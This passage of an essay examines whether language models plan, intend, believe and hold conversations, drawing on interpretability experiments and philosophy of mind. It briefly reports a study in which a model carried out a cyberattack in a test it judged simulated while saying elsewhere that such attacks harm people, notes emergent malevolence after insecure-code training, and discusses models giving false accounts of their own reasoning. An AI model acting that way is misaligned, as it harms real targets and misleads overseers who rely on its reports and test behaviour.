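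*Narrative World Model* (2026) provides clearer evidence that a long text makes a model less accurate. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 176 questions that each required combining several facts from a story. It got every question right when given only the chapters that contained the evidence. When given all the chapters up to that point, typically about 80,000 tokens, it got 85 percent right and missed 26. It had the same evidence both times, so it must have had trouble finding or using it in the longer text. People would no doubt also do better with only the relevant chapters, but the test did not include any people.

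In *Reading Between the Chapters* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, worked through whole books and wrote questions for such a test. A reader can answer them only by relating passages that are far apart. Some are about why the book places one part before another. Claude wrote one reference answer to each question, and GPT-5.7 Sol independently wrote a second. Using models this way makes demanding tests much cheaper to produce, but the two models might agree on an interpretation that experienced human readers would find shallow.

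Most tests require no interpretation. *NARRABENCH* (Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper, 2025) surveyed 78 sets of tests and estimated that they cover only about 27 percent of what understanding a narrative involves. The tests include almost nothing on style, whose perspective a passage takes or how a story creates suspense, and few allow for questions with more than one good answer. A model's score on a book-length test therefore mainly measures how well it knows what happened in the book.

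### How a person and a model get through a book

A person reads a novel over days or weeks and forgets most of its sentences. Hicke and colleagues cite research showing that people recalling longer stories tend to summarise them and lose exact details. The participants in PRELUDE formed a hypothesis and went back to the book to check it, and they overlooked things when they were tired. A model can process the same novel in a few minutes and still has every word available when it answers.

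These are mostly differences of method. Someone who checks a name on page 40 doesn't understand the novel any less than someone who remembers the name, and reading quickly is not a fault if the reader misses nothing. Perfect access to the words doesn't guarantee understanding either, since a printed copy also contains every word.

A reader who can't connect distant parts of a novel has missed what it is about. Interpreters have long described reading as a circle, in which understanding the parts and understanding the whole depend on each other. For example, someone who knows how a detective novel ends can reread the opening and notice that the helpful doctor was lying. A typical language model processes the opening before anything in the last chapter can affect it, so it has to make the connection later, when it answers or writes out its reasoning. This could work just as well, and the errors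 of Claude Opus 4.8 suggest that it often does, but not always.

People's feelings as they read also help them notice what matters. A model can learn some of what matters from other readers. *More Reader Data or a Better Teacher?* (2026) tested how well seven recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, could predict which sentences on a page crowds of readers would highlight. None clearly beat Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best single model in July, so general progress in AI had brought little improvement at this task. Even a perfect score would show only that a model could predict what strikes people, which it might do without feeling anything. But unless understanding requires experience, feeling may be only one way to find the important passages.

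Gadamer held that understanding a book includes applying it to one's own situation. Suppose two people finish Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, in which an ageing butler realises what his devotion to his employer has cost him. They agree about everything in the novel, but only one of them starts to wonder about her own job. Gadamer would think her reading went further. It seems more natural to say that both understood the novel and one of them also applied it to her own life. In that case a model can understand the butler without having a career to regret. A harder objection is that someone who had never regretted anything could not fully grasp what the butler feels. Readers can understand a character's loss without having shared it, but they have all had losses of their own.

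## Looking for intentions inside the model

Tests with stories and novels compare a model's answers with people's. They reveal little about what happens before an answer appears, where one would expect a mind to make a difference. A friend who begins to say "To fetch her umbrella" usually has the umbrella in mind before she says the word. The study guide's page has no inner states, so nothing in the page led to the word.

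For every token, a model computes long lists of numbers, and these inner states produce its next word. They might concern only that word, or also something the model will write later. One of the clearest tests uses a two-line poem.

### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

The second line of a rhyming couplet must end with a word that rhymes and makes sense. A model could write most of the line and then look for a rhyme that fits, or it could choose the rhyme first and write a line that leads up to it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, investigated which method Claude 3.5 Haiku uses. They expected it to improvise, leaving the rhyme until the end.

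The individual units of a network are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second program to approximate Claude's computations with 30 million features. These are patterns of activity that often correspond to something a person can name, such as a word or a sound. For a given prompt, the researchers traced how the features influenced one another and the word that Claude wrote. The second program is an imperfect copy, so the tracing produced only a hypothesis. They tested it by changing the matching activity in Claude itself and looking at what Claude then wrote.

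The researchers asked Claude for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" in the middle of the line, by activating features that prepare for a comparison. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has a different ending and no comparison.

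The researchers could also insert an ending they chose. After the line "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Claude normally wrote about the "peaceful night". When they activated features for "green" at the line break, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". With "rabbit" features, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". They tried both words in a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the inserted word 70 percent of the time. One of the lines they list as a success ends with "a timid hare", which suggests that the "rabbit" features carry some of the word's meaning as well as its sound.

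Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence of how Claude normally works than inserting "green", because it shows that activity already present at the line break was controlling the ending. Inserting "green" shows only that activity there can control it. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may not always plan, or their tool may have missed some of its plans. Across all the kinds of prompt they tried, tracing gave a satisfying explanation about a quarter of the time.

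### Planning in other models

Outside researchers cannot repeat this experiment on Claude, because Anthropic does not publish the model's weights. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) developed a simpler method and applied it to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activity at the end of many lines that rhyme with "sing", did the same for lines that rhyme with "light", and added the difference to the model's activity at the end of a new line. Before this change, Google's Gemma 2 9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After it, the model wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as a correct rhyme normally did.

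This result alone is weak evidence of planning. The researchers often made the change at the last word of the first line, where it may have altered the model's record of how that word sounds. Even a model that looked for a rhyme only at the end of the second line would then choose the wrong one. Maar and colleagues therefore also examined the middle of the second line. They took lines that models had written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed the last word, and had the model complete the line without seeing the first line. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would explain, so the earlier words do seem to have been leading up to that rhyme.

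They found something similar when models answered questions. A model that is going to answer "an elephant" has to choose "an" before it writes the noun. The researchers could change the noun and influence the words before it by changing the model's activity near the end of the question.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that describes a model's activity directly in ordinary language. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the descriptions show a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". It is reassuring that a different technique gives the same result, though both come from the same company.

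### Is a planned rhyme an intention?

Someone who says "an umbrella" has also prepared the noun before saying "an", but she probably wouldn't say she had formed an intention to use it. People automatically plan a few words ahead whenever they speak. If such planning were enough for an intention, a network with a billion parameters would have intentions too, which many people would take as a reason to require more than planning.

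According to the philosopher Michael Bratman, someone who intends to do something has settled on it and chooses her other actions to fit. The "rabbit" features partly match this, because Claude chose the words in the middle of the line to suit the planned ending. But the "habit" features were active at the same time, so at the line break Claude was more like a poet considering two rhymes than one who had settled on a rhyme.

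G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested whether a model commits to a topic. They gave Llama 3.1 70B open-ended requests, such as to think of a food or a historical figure and explain why it is interesting. In 50 attempts at each request, the chat model returned to a single topic much more often than the base model did. This resembles the test that could show whether GPT-4 had settled on Robespierre before it described "Marion Starlight". But a model that strongly prefers one topic may still not choose it until the moment it has to name it.

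G. and Lindsey therefore forced the model to begin its answer with a topic they had chosen, using an opening such as "Haggis is". The chat model was then less certain about its next words than when the same opening followed a request to describe haggis. The base model showed the opposite pattern. The chat model may have been less certain because it had to abandon a topic it had already chosen, or simply because haggis was an unexpected topic.

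These findings bear on the claim that models lack the intentions needed for meaningful speech. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's undemanding account, an implicit intention is a connection from inner representations to behaviour, and the "rabbit" features come close to providing that connection. A communicative intention requires much more. Claude planned to end a line with "rabbit", but nothing in the experiment suggests that it aimed to communicate anything to a reader.

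### A word put into the model's mouth

People can usually tell whether they meant to say something. Jack Lindsey, who also led the couplet study, tested whether models can do this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2025). Lindsey gave Claude models a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked what word came to mind. Users can write part of a model's reply for it, so Lindsey filled in a random word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models usually said they hadn't meant to say it.

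A model could do this by rereading the conversation and noticing, as any outsider could, that "bread" is an odd reply, or by consulting some record of what it had been about to say. To find out which, Lindsey inserted a pattern for "bread" into the model's activity at the point where it read the sentence. The written conversation stayed the same, but Claude Opus 4.1 now tended to accept "bread" as its own word and made up a reason for having thought of it.

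Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and measured how often the model apologised for the word or called it an accident. Inserting the matching pattern significantly reduced these apologies, but only in layers slightly over halfway through the network. As a control, Lindsey inserted patterns for other words. The effect also did not appear when Lindsey inserted the matching pattern after the forced word, while the model was reading the question about it. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many of the other models showed a smaller one.

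The study's figure of about 20 percent comes from a different test, in which Lindsey told the model that a "thought" might be injected into its activity and asked whether it noticed one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about that share of trials. In 100 trials with no injection, it never reported one. In one failed trial, with "ocean" injected, the model denied noticing anything and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

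Lindsey describes the record that the model uses as its earlier "intentions", meaning its prediction of its own reply. Alternatively, the inserted pattern may have changed what the sentence seemed to be about, which would make "bread" a sensible response. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, so its wording had survived, but its associations may have changed.

G. and Lindsey's test on Llama 3.1 70B raises the same problem. They asked the model to answer a request and then report whether somebody else had written the start of its answer. When somebody else had written it, the model gave the correct verdict a probability of 56 to 99 percent, depending on the topic. The researchers then replaced the model's stored record of a request like "Think of a food" with the record from "Describe haggis", and left the answer about haggis unchanged. The probability of the correct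 verdict fell to 16 percent for one of the five topics and below 1 percent for the others. When the model had written the whole answer itself, the same replacement could make it report that somebody else had written the start.

G. and Lindsey call the stored record the model's intent, but it could equally be a memory of the request. A model with a record of being asked to describe haggis would classify an answer about haggis as normal and one about pizza as suspicious, even if it had intended neither. Both experiments show that a model's claim to have meant a word depends partly on its earlier internal activity, which a printed page doesn't have. They don't establish whether that activity was an intention.

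The invented explanation for "bread" is also a reason to distrust what models write about themselves. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once, one estimating that the sum is near 92 and the other working out that it ends in 5. When they asked how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. People invent explanations too. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Many didn't notice and explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. They had still made a choice, so a false explanation doesn't show that there was no choice to explain.

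### Replications and criticisms

Most of the follow-up work concerns injected thoughts, not disowned words. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, point out that an inserted pattern might make a model more inclined to answer "yes" to any question. In Llama 3.1 8B, early insertions appeared to produce detection rates as high as 97 percent. But the same insertions increased the model's tendency to say "yes" just as much when it was asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.999, so a "yes" was not evidence that the model had detected anything. The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* uses a similar check to argue that current open models do not introspect.

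Lindsey had run this check on Opus 4.1 and found no general shift towards "yes", so the criticism does not obviously apply to the original result. Hahami and colleagues also gave their small model a harder task, inserting a pattern into one of ten sentences and asking which one. The model answered correctly up to 88 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing, and a tendency to say yes cannot explain that. It could do this only when the pattern was inserted in the early layers.

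Other results are mixed. The forum post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a failure with a much larger open model, but it tested only two concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang, Lindsey and others, found moderate rates of detection and no false alarms across varied prompts. Detection was strongest when the model answered as its trained assistant character. In *Latent Introspection*, a model wrote that no one had injected a concept, although its internal activity clearly registered the injection. Adding accurate information about AI introspection to the prompt raised its sensitivity from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms increased by only 0.6 percentage points.

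Some models therefore seem able to report on their own activity, but unreliably, and a change of wording can make a large difference. This ability is also different from having intentions, since a person can notice an odd thought without having meant to think it.

### When does an inner state represent something?

Calling a pattern of activity "the rabbit features" suggests that it represents rabbits, or at least the word "rabbit". In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein survey four kinds of theory about what representation requires and argue that language models meet the main conditions of each.

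On informational theories, a state represents something by carrying information about it. Probes show that models have many such states, but this condition is easy to meet. Even a wet pavement, which has no beliefs, carries information about rain. Causal theories also require the state to affect what the system does. The "rabbit" features met this requirement because suppressing them changed the line.

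Structural theories require relations among the inner states to match relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map match distances between towns. One feature for one word cannot show such a match, but the Othello network's states for the 64 squares come closer. Teleosemantic theories, such as Dretske's, require a state to have the *function* of carrying its information. Training may give a model's states the function of tracking text and not the world, but this matters less for a planned rhyme, because the plan is about a word in a text.

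Beckmann and Queloz discuss a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. The feature reaches its highest levels only for that bridge, so it isn't a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. When researchers raised the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature affects what Claude says. Without this result, a sceptic could reply that any system that predicts text well will contain something that correlates with the bridge.

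That answer shows that the feature affects what Claude writes. It was also a mistake, which matters because many philosophers think that a state represents something only if it can *mis*represent it. Pavement that is wet because someone emptied a bucket over it does not misrepresent rain. According to Beckmann and Queloz, training may give a feature a function, so that activating it for the wrong thing counts as an error.

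### When is a representation a belief?

A belief, such as the belief that Dallas is in Texas, has to be true or false, unlike a representation of a rabbit. Levinstein and another philosopher, Daniel Herrmann, have proposed four requirements for calling a state inside a language model a belief.

The first is accuracy. On subjects that the model has had a chance to learn about, the state should usually mark true statements as true, though it can sometimes be wrong, as people's beliefs are. The second is coherence. If a probe reads from the model's activity how probable it takes a statement *A* to be, the results should roughly obey

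P(*A*) + P(not *A*) = 1

A model that gave a probability of 0.9 to "Ines left her umbrella at the bakery" and 0.4 to its denial would break this rule, since the two add up to 1.3 rather than 1. The third requirement, uniformity, is that the same kind of state should mark truth across different subjects. A probe that works for statements about cities but fails for statements about animals has probably found something other than belief. The fourth, use, is that the state should influence what the model writes or does, because a belief without that influence would be odd.

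Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier found that probes trained to separate true statements from false ones could fail when the statements contained the word "not". The probes had apparently learned to detect something that usually accompanies truth. The models may still have had beliefs that a better probe could have found.

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, Claude wrote "Sacramento". Claude had evidently used the information that Dallas is in Texas, although the researchers also found a shortcut that led more directly from Dallas to Austin.

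If Claude has a belief about Dallas, the belief is probably in its weights rather than in this passing activity. A person still believes that Dallas is in Texas while she is asleep, though the thought comes to mind only when she needs it. The activity the researchers altered is more like that thought than like the belief.

Critics can object that such states are too local to be beliefs, because a belief should be available whenever it is relevant. A model may use a fact correctly in one sentence and ignore it in another. For example, the model that expected David to look for the wine in the garage could not say that he had put it there. People do not fully meet this standard either. Someone may know that her office has moved and still drive to the old building. We still say that she knows where her office is, because she gets it right in most other situations. If the four requirements are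 a matter of degree, a model's states can be more belief-like on some subjects than on others. This seems a fairer description of present evidence than saying that models simply have or lack beliefs.

### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three tiers. *Conceptual understanding* connects the different ways in which one thing can appear, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does. *State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes. *Principled understanding* finds a rule behind many separate facts.

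In the paragraph about Ines, a model with conceptual understanding would connect "umbrella" with other descriptions of the same object. With state-of-the-world understanding, it would represent the umbrella as being at the bakery, and update the location if Ines fetched it. With principled understanding, it would connect her return with a general rule about why people go back for things. A model could give the right answer about Ines with only some of this understanding.

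Some of the best evidence for the third tier comes from small networks that learn arithmetic. A researcher once accidentally left a training run going after the network had memorised its examples and seemed to have stopped improving. The network later abruptly began to solve problems it had never seen. During this change, which researchers call "grokking", a network usually becomes simpler inside, as if it had replaced a long list of answers with a rule. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the rule one such network had learned for adding numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock. It turned the numbers into angles and combined the angles, which works for every pair of numbers.

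Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with sums of single digits, which it has memorised, as many people have. The feature that handles numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active in very different settings, such as when it helps Claude predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal whose founding year Claude has to work out. This method is more general than a list of sums, but less tidy than the clock network's rule.

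Beckmann and Queloz think that mixtures like this are typical of models, so a shortcut may produce an answer even when the model also has the right rule. A reader who understands why Ines turned back will probably also understand why someone returns for a forgotten phone, but one correct answer from a model is weaker evidence that it will answer a similar question correctly.

### Can looking inside reveal a mind?

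Cappelen and Dever reject this approach. They think we should start by describing what a system does in ordinary terms, and that facts about its inner workings cannot show whether it has beliefs or intentions. We credit our friends with intentions without knowing anything about their neurons. On Cappelen and Dever's view, if someone asks Claude for a couplet and Claude writes one, it has acted, and acting requires intention. The case for a mind would therefore be just as strong if researchers had not found "rabbit" at the line break.

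No mechanism inside the model is labelled as a belief. Lindsey and colleagues could name the "rabbit" features only by looking at the texts in which those features were active, so they relied on behaviour from the start.

But behaviour alone doesn't always show whether a system intended what it wrote. Block's table of conversations would also write a couplet on request, and the main reason to deny that it intended anything is that it only looks up its lines. A model that improvised and one that planned ahead could both have written the line about the starving rabbit. Whether the model planned the line is relevant to whether it meant to end with "rabbit", and the researchers found out by looking inside the model.

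## The chatbot as conversation partner

We can ask a chatbot whether it meant what it said, as we usually would a friend. Suppose a reader puzzled by *The Remains of the Day* asks a chatbot about the night the butler's father dies. The butler, who narrates the novel, keeps serving his employer's guests and never says he was upset. The chatbot writes, "I think the narrator is lying." When the reader asks why, it points out that the butler's employer tells him he looks as though he is crying. The reader objects that the butler is deceiving himself more than us, and the chatbot agrees that "lying" was too strong.

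If a friend had made the same remark, you would assume that she believes, or at least suspects, that the butler is hiding something. You would also assume that she remembers what the two of you have said so far, and that she would change her mind if you gave her a good reason. She also has a reputation to lose, since you would trust her less next time if it turned out that she hadn't read the book.

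### Which of these the chatbot has

While the chatbot answers, it has access to every word that either side has written in the exchange, which is more than the friend can recall. But unless the system keeps a record, the chatbot will have no access to the discussion tomorrow, when the friend will probably still remember it.

The chatbot also accepted a correction, but this is weak evidence of understanding unless it would have resisted a bad one. Suppose the reader had objected that the employer never mentions crying. A good conversation partner would have defended the original point, and a chatbot that gave way would only have been agreeable.

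The chatbot has much less of a reputation at stake than a human conversation partner. People compare chatbots and stop using unreliable ones, but the company loses the customers. Developers can retrain a model that gives bad answers, which may make it more accurate without giving it any reason to care what this reader thinks of it.

It is harder to tell whether there is a belief behind the words. A belief should influence what someone does as well as what she says. If the chatbot believes that the butler hides his grief, its summary of the novel later in the conversation shouldn't take his account at face value. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's model Mythos 5 in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a report that the UK AI Security Institute published in October. They found that the model often said, when they asked it separately, that a cyberattack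 would harm real people, yet it carried out the attack in the test, where it frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated. Either the answer didn't express the belief that guided the attack, or the model believed different things in the two settings. People also act against what they say, but we can usually ask them about it later and get an explanation from someone who was there.

### Is it a real conversation?

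In *Conversing with a Conversational Agent*, Denis (2026) rejects the view that the exchange about the butler only simulates a conversation because one side has no mind. Denis compares conversation to multiplication, which a computer performs rather than simulates, much as Searle's critics compared understanding to chess. Conversation consists of addressing someone, responding to what they have said, challenging it and changing the direction of the discussion. The chatbot's explanation depended on the reader's question, and its retraction depended on the objection. A book can change a reader's mind, but its words stay the same whatever the reader asks, as Plato complained.

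Denis does not conclude that the chatbot has a mind, and this definition of conversation would not support that conclusion. Block's table of conversations would also meet the definition, since each of its replies depends on everything that came before.

Denis thinks a chatbot lacks responsibility. According to the philosopher Robert Brandom, someone who asserts something takes on a commitment, and other people may ask her to justify it or give it up. A chatbot can write the justification or the retraction, but Denis denies that it is responsible for either in the way a person would be.

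Almotahari (2025) goes further and argues that language models are not cooperative conversation partners. People who speak cooperatively care about getting things right for each other, which is a kind of respect. We owe respect to those who respect us. Almotahari thinks we owe language models no such respect, and infers that they cannot be showing it to us. The argument depends heavily on how we know that we owe them none. Someone who thought the chatbot did care about getting the butler right for this reader could reverse the argument and conclude that we owe it some respect.

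### Who says "I"?

If a chatbot's "I think the narrator is lying" expresses a belief, something must hold that belief. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers asks what that could be. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, a blog post about the paper, Congdon (2025) quotes Chalmers's report of hundreds of emails from people who think a new being has emerged from their long conversations with a language model. They often give it a name, such as "Aura", say that it has projects of its own, and are convinced that it is conscious.

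Chalmers introduces the term "quasi-belief" to describe what these people are talking to without first deciding whether it has a mind. A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a system that believes it. Interpretationists think that meeting this condition is what belief is, whereas Chalmers uses the condition only to define a new word. A philosopher who rejects interpretationism can therefore still agree that the chatbot quasi-believes that the butler is hiding his grief.

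Even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. Chalmers says a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, has them if it stores a map of the apartment. Congdon complains that even ELIZA might quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, and that we still need to find out whether a model's beliefs are real. That is true, but the term is meant to postpone this question so that we can first ask where the quasi-beliefs are.

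Chalmers considers several candidates for the speaker. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) list the conditions he thinks a good candidate should meet. The candidate should actually process what the user writes and produce the replies. It should be a single unified system that lasts through the conversation. It should have reasonably coherent beliefs and desires, and these should be the ones it appears to have.

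One candidate for the conversation partner is the model itself, the mathematical function that its design and weights define. This function doesn't change during a conversation, so it can't be the partner that changed its mind about the word "lying". It also behaves too differently across conversations to have one coherent set of opinions. For example, it may be defending the butler's honesty in another conversation because a student has asked for help with an essay.

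A second candidate is the hardware, but there may be no single machine that took part in the whole discussion of the butler. A company's servers in New York may process the reader's first message, servers in Texas the second and servers in California the third. Each machine also handles many other people's conversations at the same time.

Chalmers therefore looks for something that belongs to the conversation and not to any machine. A *virtual instance* is the model as it runs in one conversation, whichever computers do the work, just as a phone call remains one call while the phone switches from mast to mast. But some services also switch models during a conversation, for instance from a fast one to one that reasons at length. Chalmers prefers a *thread* because it lets the speaker survive this change. A thread is a series of instances in which each receives the conversation so far from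 the one before. This link is a kind of memory, which fits Chalmers's sympathy for the view that a person's identity over time depends more on psychological connections than on having the same body.

Chalmers illustrates this with the television series *Severance*, whose characters each have a work self and a home self that share a body but not memories. Two conversations with the same model are a little like those two selves. If the reader opens a new conversation tomorrow and asks whether the chatbot still thinks the butler is lying, on Chalmers's view she will be talking to a different speaker, which cannot take back what the first one said.

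Congdon points out that one could, in principle, alternate between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet at every token, and expects the text would still be coherent. Congdon concludes that threads exist, if at all, only at the scale of single tokens. But a single token is too short to express an opinion. The example better supports the conclusion that a thread can be coherent even when little besides the text connects its parts.

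### One conversation, several data centres

The philosopher Jonathan Birch argued in 2025 that none of these candidates is a lasting speaker. A chatbot gives a strong impression that somebody is there throughout, but Birch says that "every step in your conversation is a separate processing event". One step may happen in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas, and only the written record of the conversation connects them. Birch compares this to a patient who sees a different doctor each time, even if each doctor leaves full notes for the next.

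In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) reply that doctors differ in their memories and dispositions, while two running copies of the same model do not. If the second doctor had exactly the first one's memories and dispositions, it would be much less odd to say that the first doctor's thoughts continued in the second.

Beckmann and Butlin add that more than the written record connects one step with the next. At each token, attention draws on what the model computed at every earlier token. In Llama 3 70B, with 8 such connections in each of 80 layers, the prediction after 100 earlier tokens draws on

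8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000

separate connections, each carrying a list of 128 numbers. So when the chatbot explains its remark about the butler, it can use its earlier processing of the remark as well as the words.

However, the same model could recompute all those numbers from the written record and get the same results. Birch can therefore say that only the record still needs to be sent from Vancouver to Virginia. Whether an exact reconstruction continues a mental state or begins a new one is an old problem about personal identity. A different model would compute different numbers from the same record. This is why Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to the thread, even though it means a conversation that switches models has two speakers.

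Birch also relies on the fact that many current models are "mixtures of experts", in which only some parts of the network handle a given piece of text. This matters less than it seems to, because the selection affects only one kind of layer, and every token still passes through the same attention layers.

Beckmann and Butlin also propose two candidates for the speaker based on personas, their word for the characters a model can adopt. One is a persona within a single conversation, and the other is one that the same model can bring to many. In support, they cite experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure computer code and it began to behave malevolently in conversations about other things. The training seems to have changed a character that appears across conversations. If such a character is the speaker, the reader may be talking to the same one tomorrow, but it won't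 remember today's conversation.

### A queen, a bard and a volleyball

Keeling and Street disagree with Birch about where to look for a chatbot's character. They think it arises in the conversation, as the user and the model each try to predict what the other will do, rather than inside any model. In *The Princess Bride*, the Dread Pirate Roberts's career continues because a series of men take his name and play the part. Several models could keep up a chatbot's character in the same way.

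They call the character a "real pattern", a term from Daniel Dennett. A pattern is real in this sense if describing it captures what happens more efficiently than listing every detail. For example, in the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by simple rules, a shape called a glider travels across the squares. We can predict where it will be without working out every square. Similarly, the easiest way to predict the chatbot's next answer about the butler is to suppose that it thinks he hides his grief.

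Keeling and Street accept that this is not always enough for a mind. They imagine two friends playing Dungeons and Dragons, Roberta as a ruthless queen and Callum as a bard. Callum can predict that the queen will snap if the bard speaks out of turn, but we don't need to suppose that the queen has a mind, because Roberta's mind explains everything the queen does. Roberta's mind also explains what happens when she stops playing to discuss the rules, which the queen's desires can't explain.

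The queen needs no mind of her own because Roberta is behind her, and the chatbot's character would not need one either if someone were behind it in the same way. The model might fill that role, but Keeling and Street reply that the model has no coherent psychology apart from its assistant character. They cite evidence that outside conversations a chat model behaves much like a base model.

The character might instead exist only in the user's imagination. In the film *Cast Away*, Chuck is alone on an island and befriends a volleyball he names Wilson. If Chuck's brother joined him, the two might disagree about what Wilson would think of their plans, and nothing about the ball could settle the disagreement. Two people who disagree about what a chatbot will say can settle it by asking the chatbot. Keeling and Street seem right to conclude that the character is not just in the user's imagination.

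But characters in novels also pass the test that Wilson fails. People who know *The Count of Monte Cristo* well agree on many of the invented pasts that would suit the Abbé Faria, and Dumas could have proved them wrong in another chapter. Faria has no mind because Dumas's mind explains what he does. So the case for the chatbot's character depends on there being no author whose mind explains what it does. Even then, the pattern might exist without any mind, because a network has learned how a helpful and well-read person writes. Keeling and Street reply that, according to interpretationism, a sufficiently useful pattern of this kind *is* a mind. They defend this conclusion only as plausible, and leave open whether interpretationism is true and whether any character is conscious.

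They also admit that some characters are too thin to count. When a user tells a model that it is a pirate, the instruction and the model's knowledge of how fictional pirates talk are enough to explain the result. One remark about a butler is not much better evidence. A long discussion in which the chatbot defended its reading, gave up part of it and applied the rest to later chapters would be stronger.

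A character can also disappear suddenly. Congdon objects that a single prompt telling the model to play a villain inverts its quasi-beliefs at once, so they look more like context-dependent predictions than psychological states. Keeling and Street suggest that such a prompt may replace one character with another, while a gradual change would be more like a person growing up. On this view, each character's beliefs stay fairly coherent, but the character is a poor conversation partner because the user can replace it mid-argument, leaving nobody to defend what it said.

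### Role play with no actor

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, also describe the chatbot as a character, but deny that any literal beliefs or intentions lie behind it. They wrote mainly about base models. To turn one into a chatbot, developers can give it an opening text that describes a helpful assistant and includes sample dialogue. The model then continues the script with what such an assistant would probably say.

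Shanahan and his co-authors think a model is less like an actor who has studied the part of Hamlet than a performer in improvised theatre, whose character takes shape as the scene goes on. Their example is the game of twenty questions, in which one player picks an object at the start and the other tries to guess it. A chatbot may give consistent answers without having picked an object. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits the same answers.

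On this view, the chatbot's remark about the butler is a line that suits the part of a perceptive reader, so it is neither sincere nor a lie. Ishiguro isn't lying either when his butler blames the strains of a hard day for how he looks. But Ishiguro had a purpose in writing the line, while Shanahan and colleagues say that it is role play "all the way down" and that the model has no beliefs or goals of its own behind the role.

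Developers now train their models at length to play one particular assistant, so the character is much less improvised than it was in 2023. In the experiments on Llama 3.1 70B, the chat model returned to the same topic far more consistently than the base model. Shanahan and colleagues noted that a model could commit to an object by writing it down in a hidden monologue, and models that reason before they answer can do this.

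It does not always matter whether a system is only playing a part, since a person who receives a threatening email has the same problem either way. Shanahan and colleagues concede that when a chatbot can send emails, the difference between acting for itself and playing a character that does "starts to look a little moot".

### What we can learn from make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that people who talk to chatbots are usually playing a game of make-believe. Children who pretend that the floor is lava don't believe it, but they follow the game's rules about what to imagine and where to step. A chatbot's text similarly leads users to imagine that somebody has told them something.

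Joseph Weizenbaum thought his secretary was deluded when she asked to be alone with ELIZA, but Mallory doubts it. If the secretary had taken the program for a person, she might have worried about switching the computer off at night. She was probably more like someone who cries when a character dies in a play, and she wanted privacy because she was typing about personal matters.

By the same test, some users today are not pretending. The people who write to Chalmers are concerned about Aura's future, as we would expect if they believed that Aura exists. Mallory accepts that some people are deluded about chatbots and argues only that this isn't the normal case. The theory also covers only the chatbots of its time.

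We can learn facts from make-believe. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines Italy as a boot and learns where the town is. When we use a pocket calculator, we treat it as if it were answering our questions, and we get the right sum. People who use a Ouija board make believe in much the same way but learn nothing, because the letters aren't reliably connected with the facts. If Siri gives Ouagadougou as the capital of Burkina Faso, we can learn that fact because of how developers built Siri. Mallory calls such an answer quasi-testimony.

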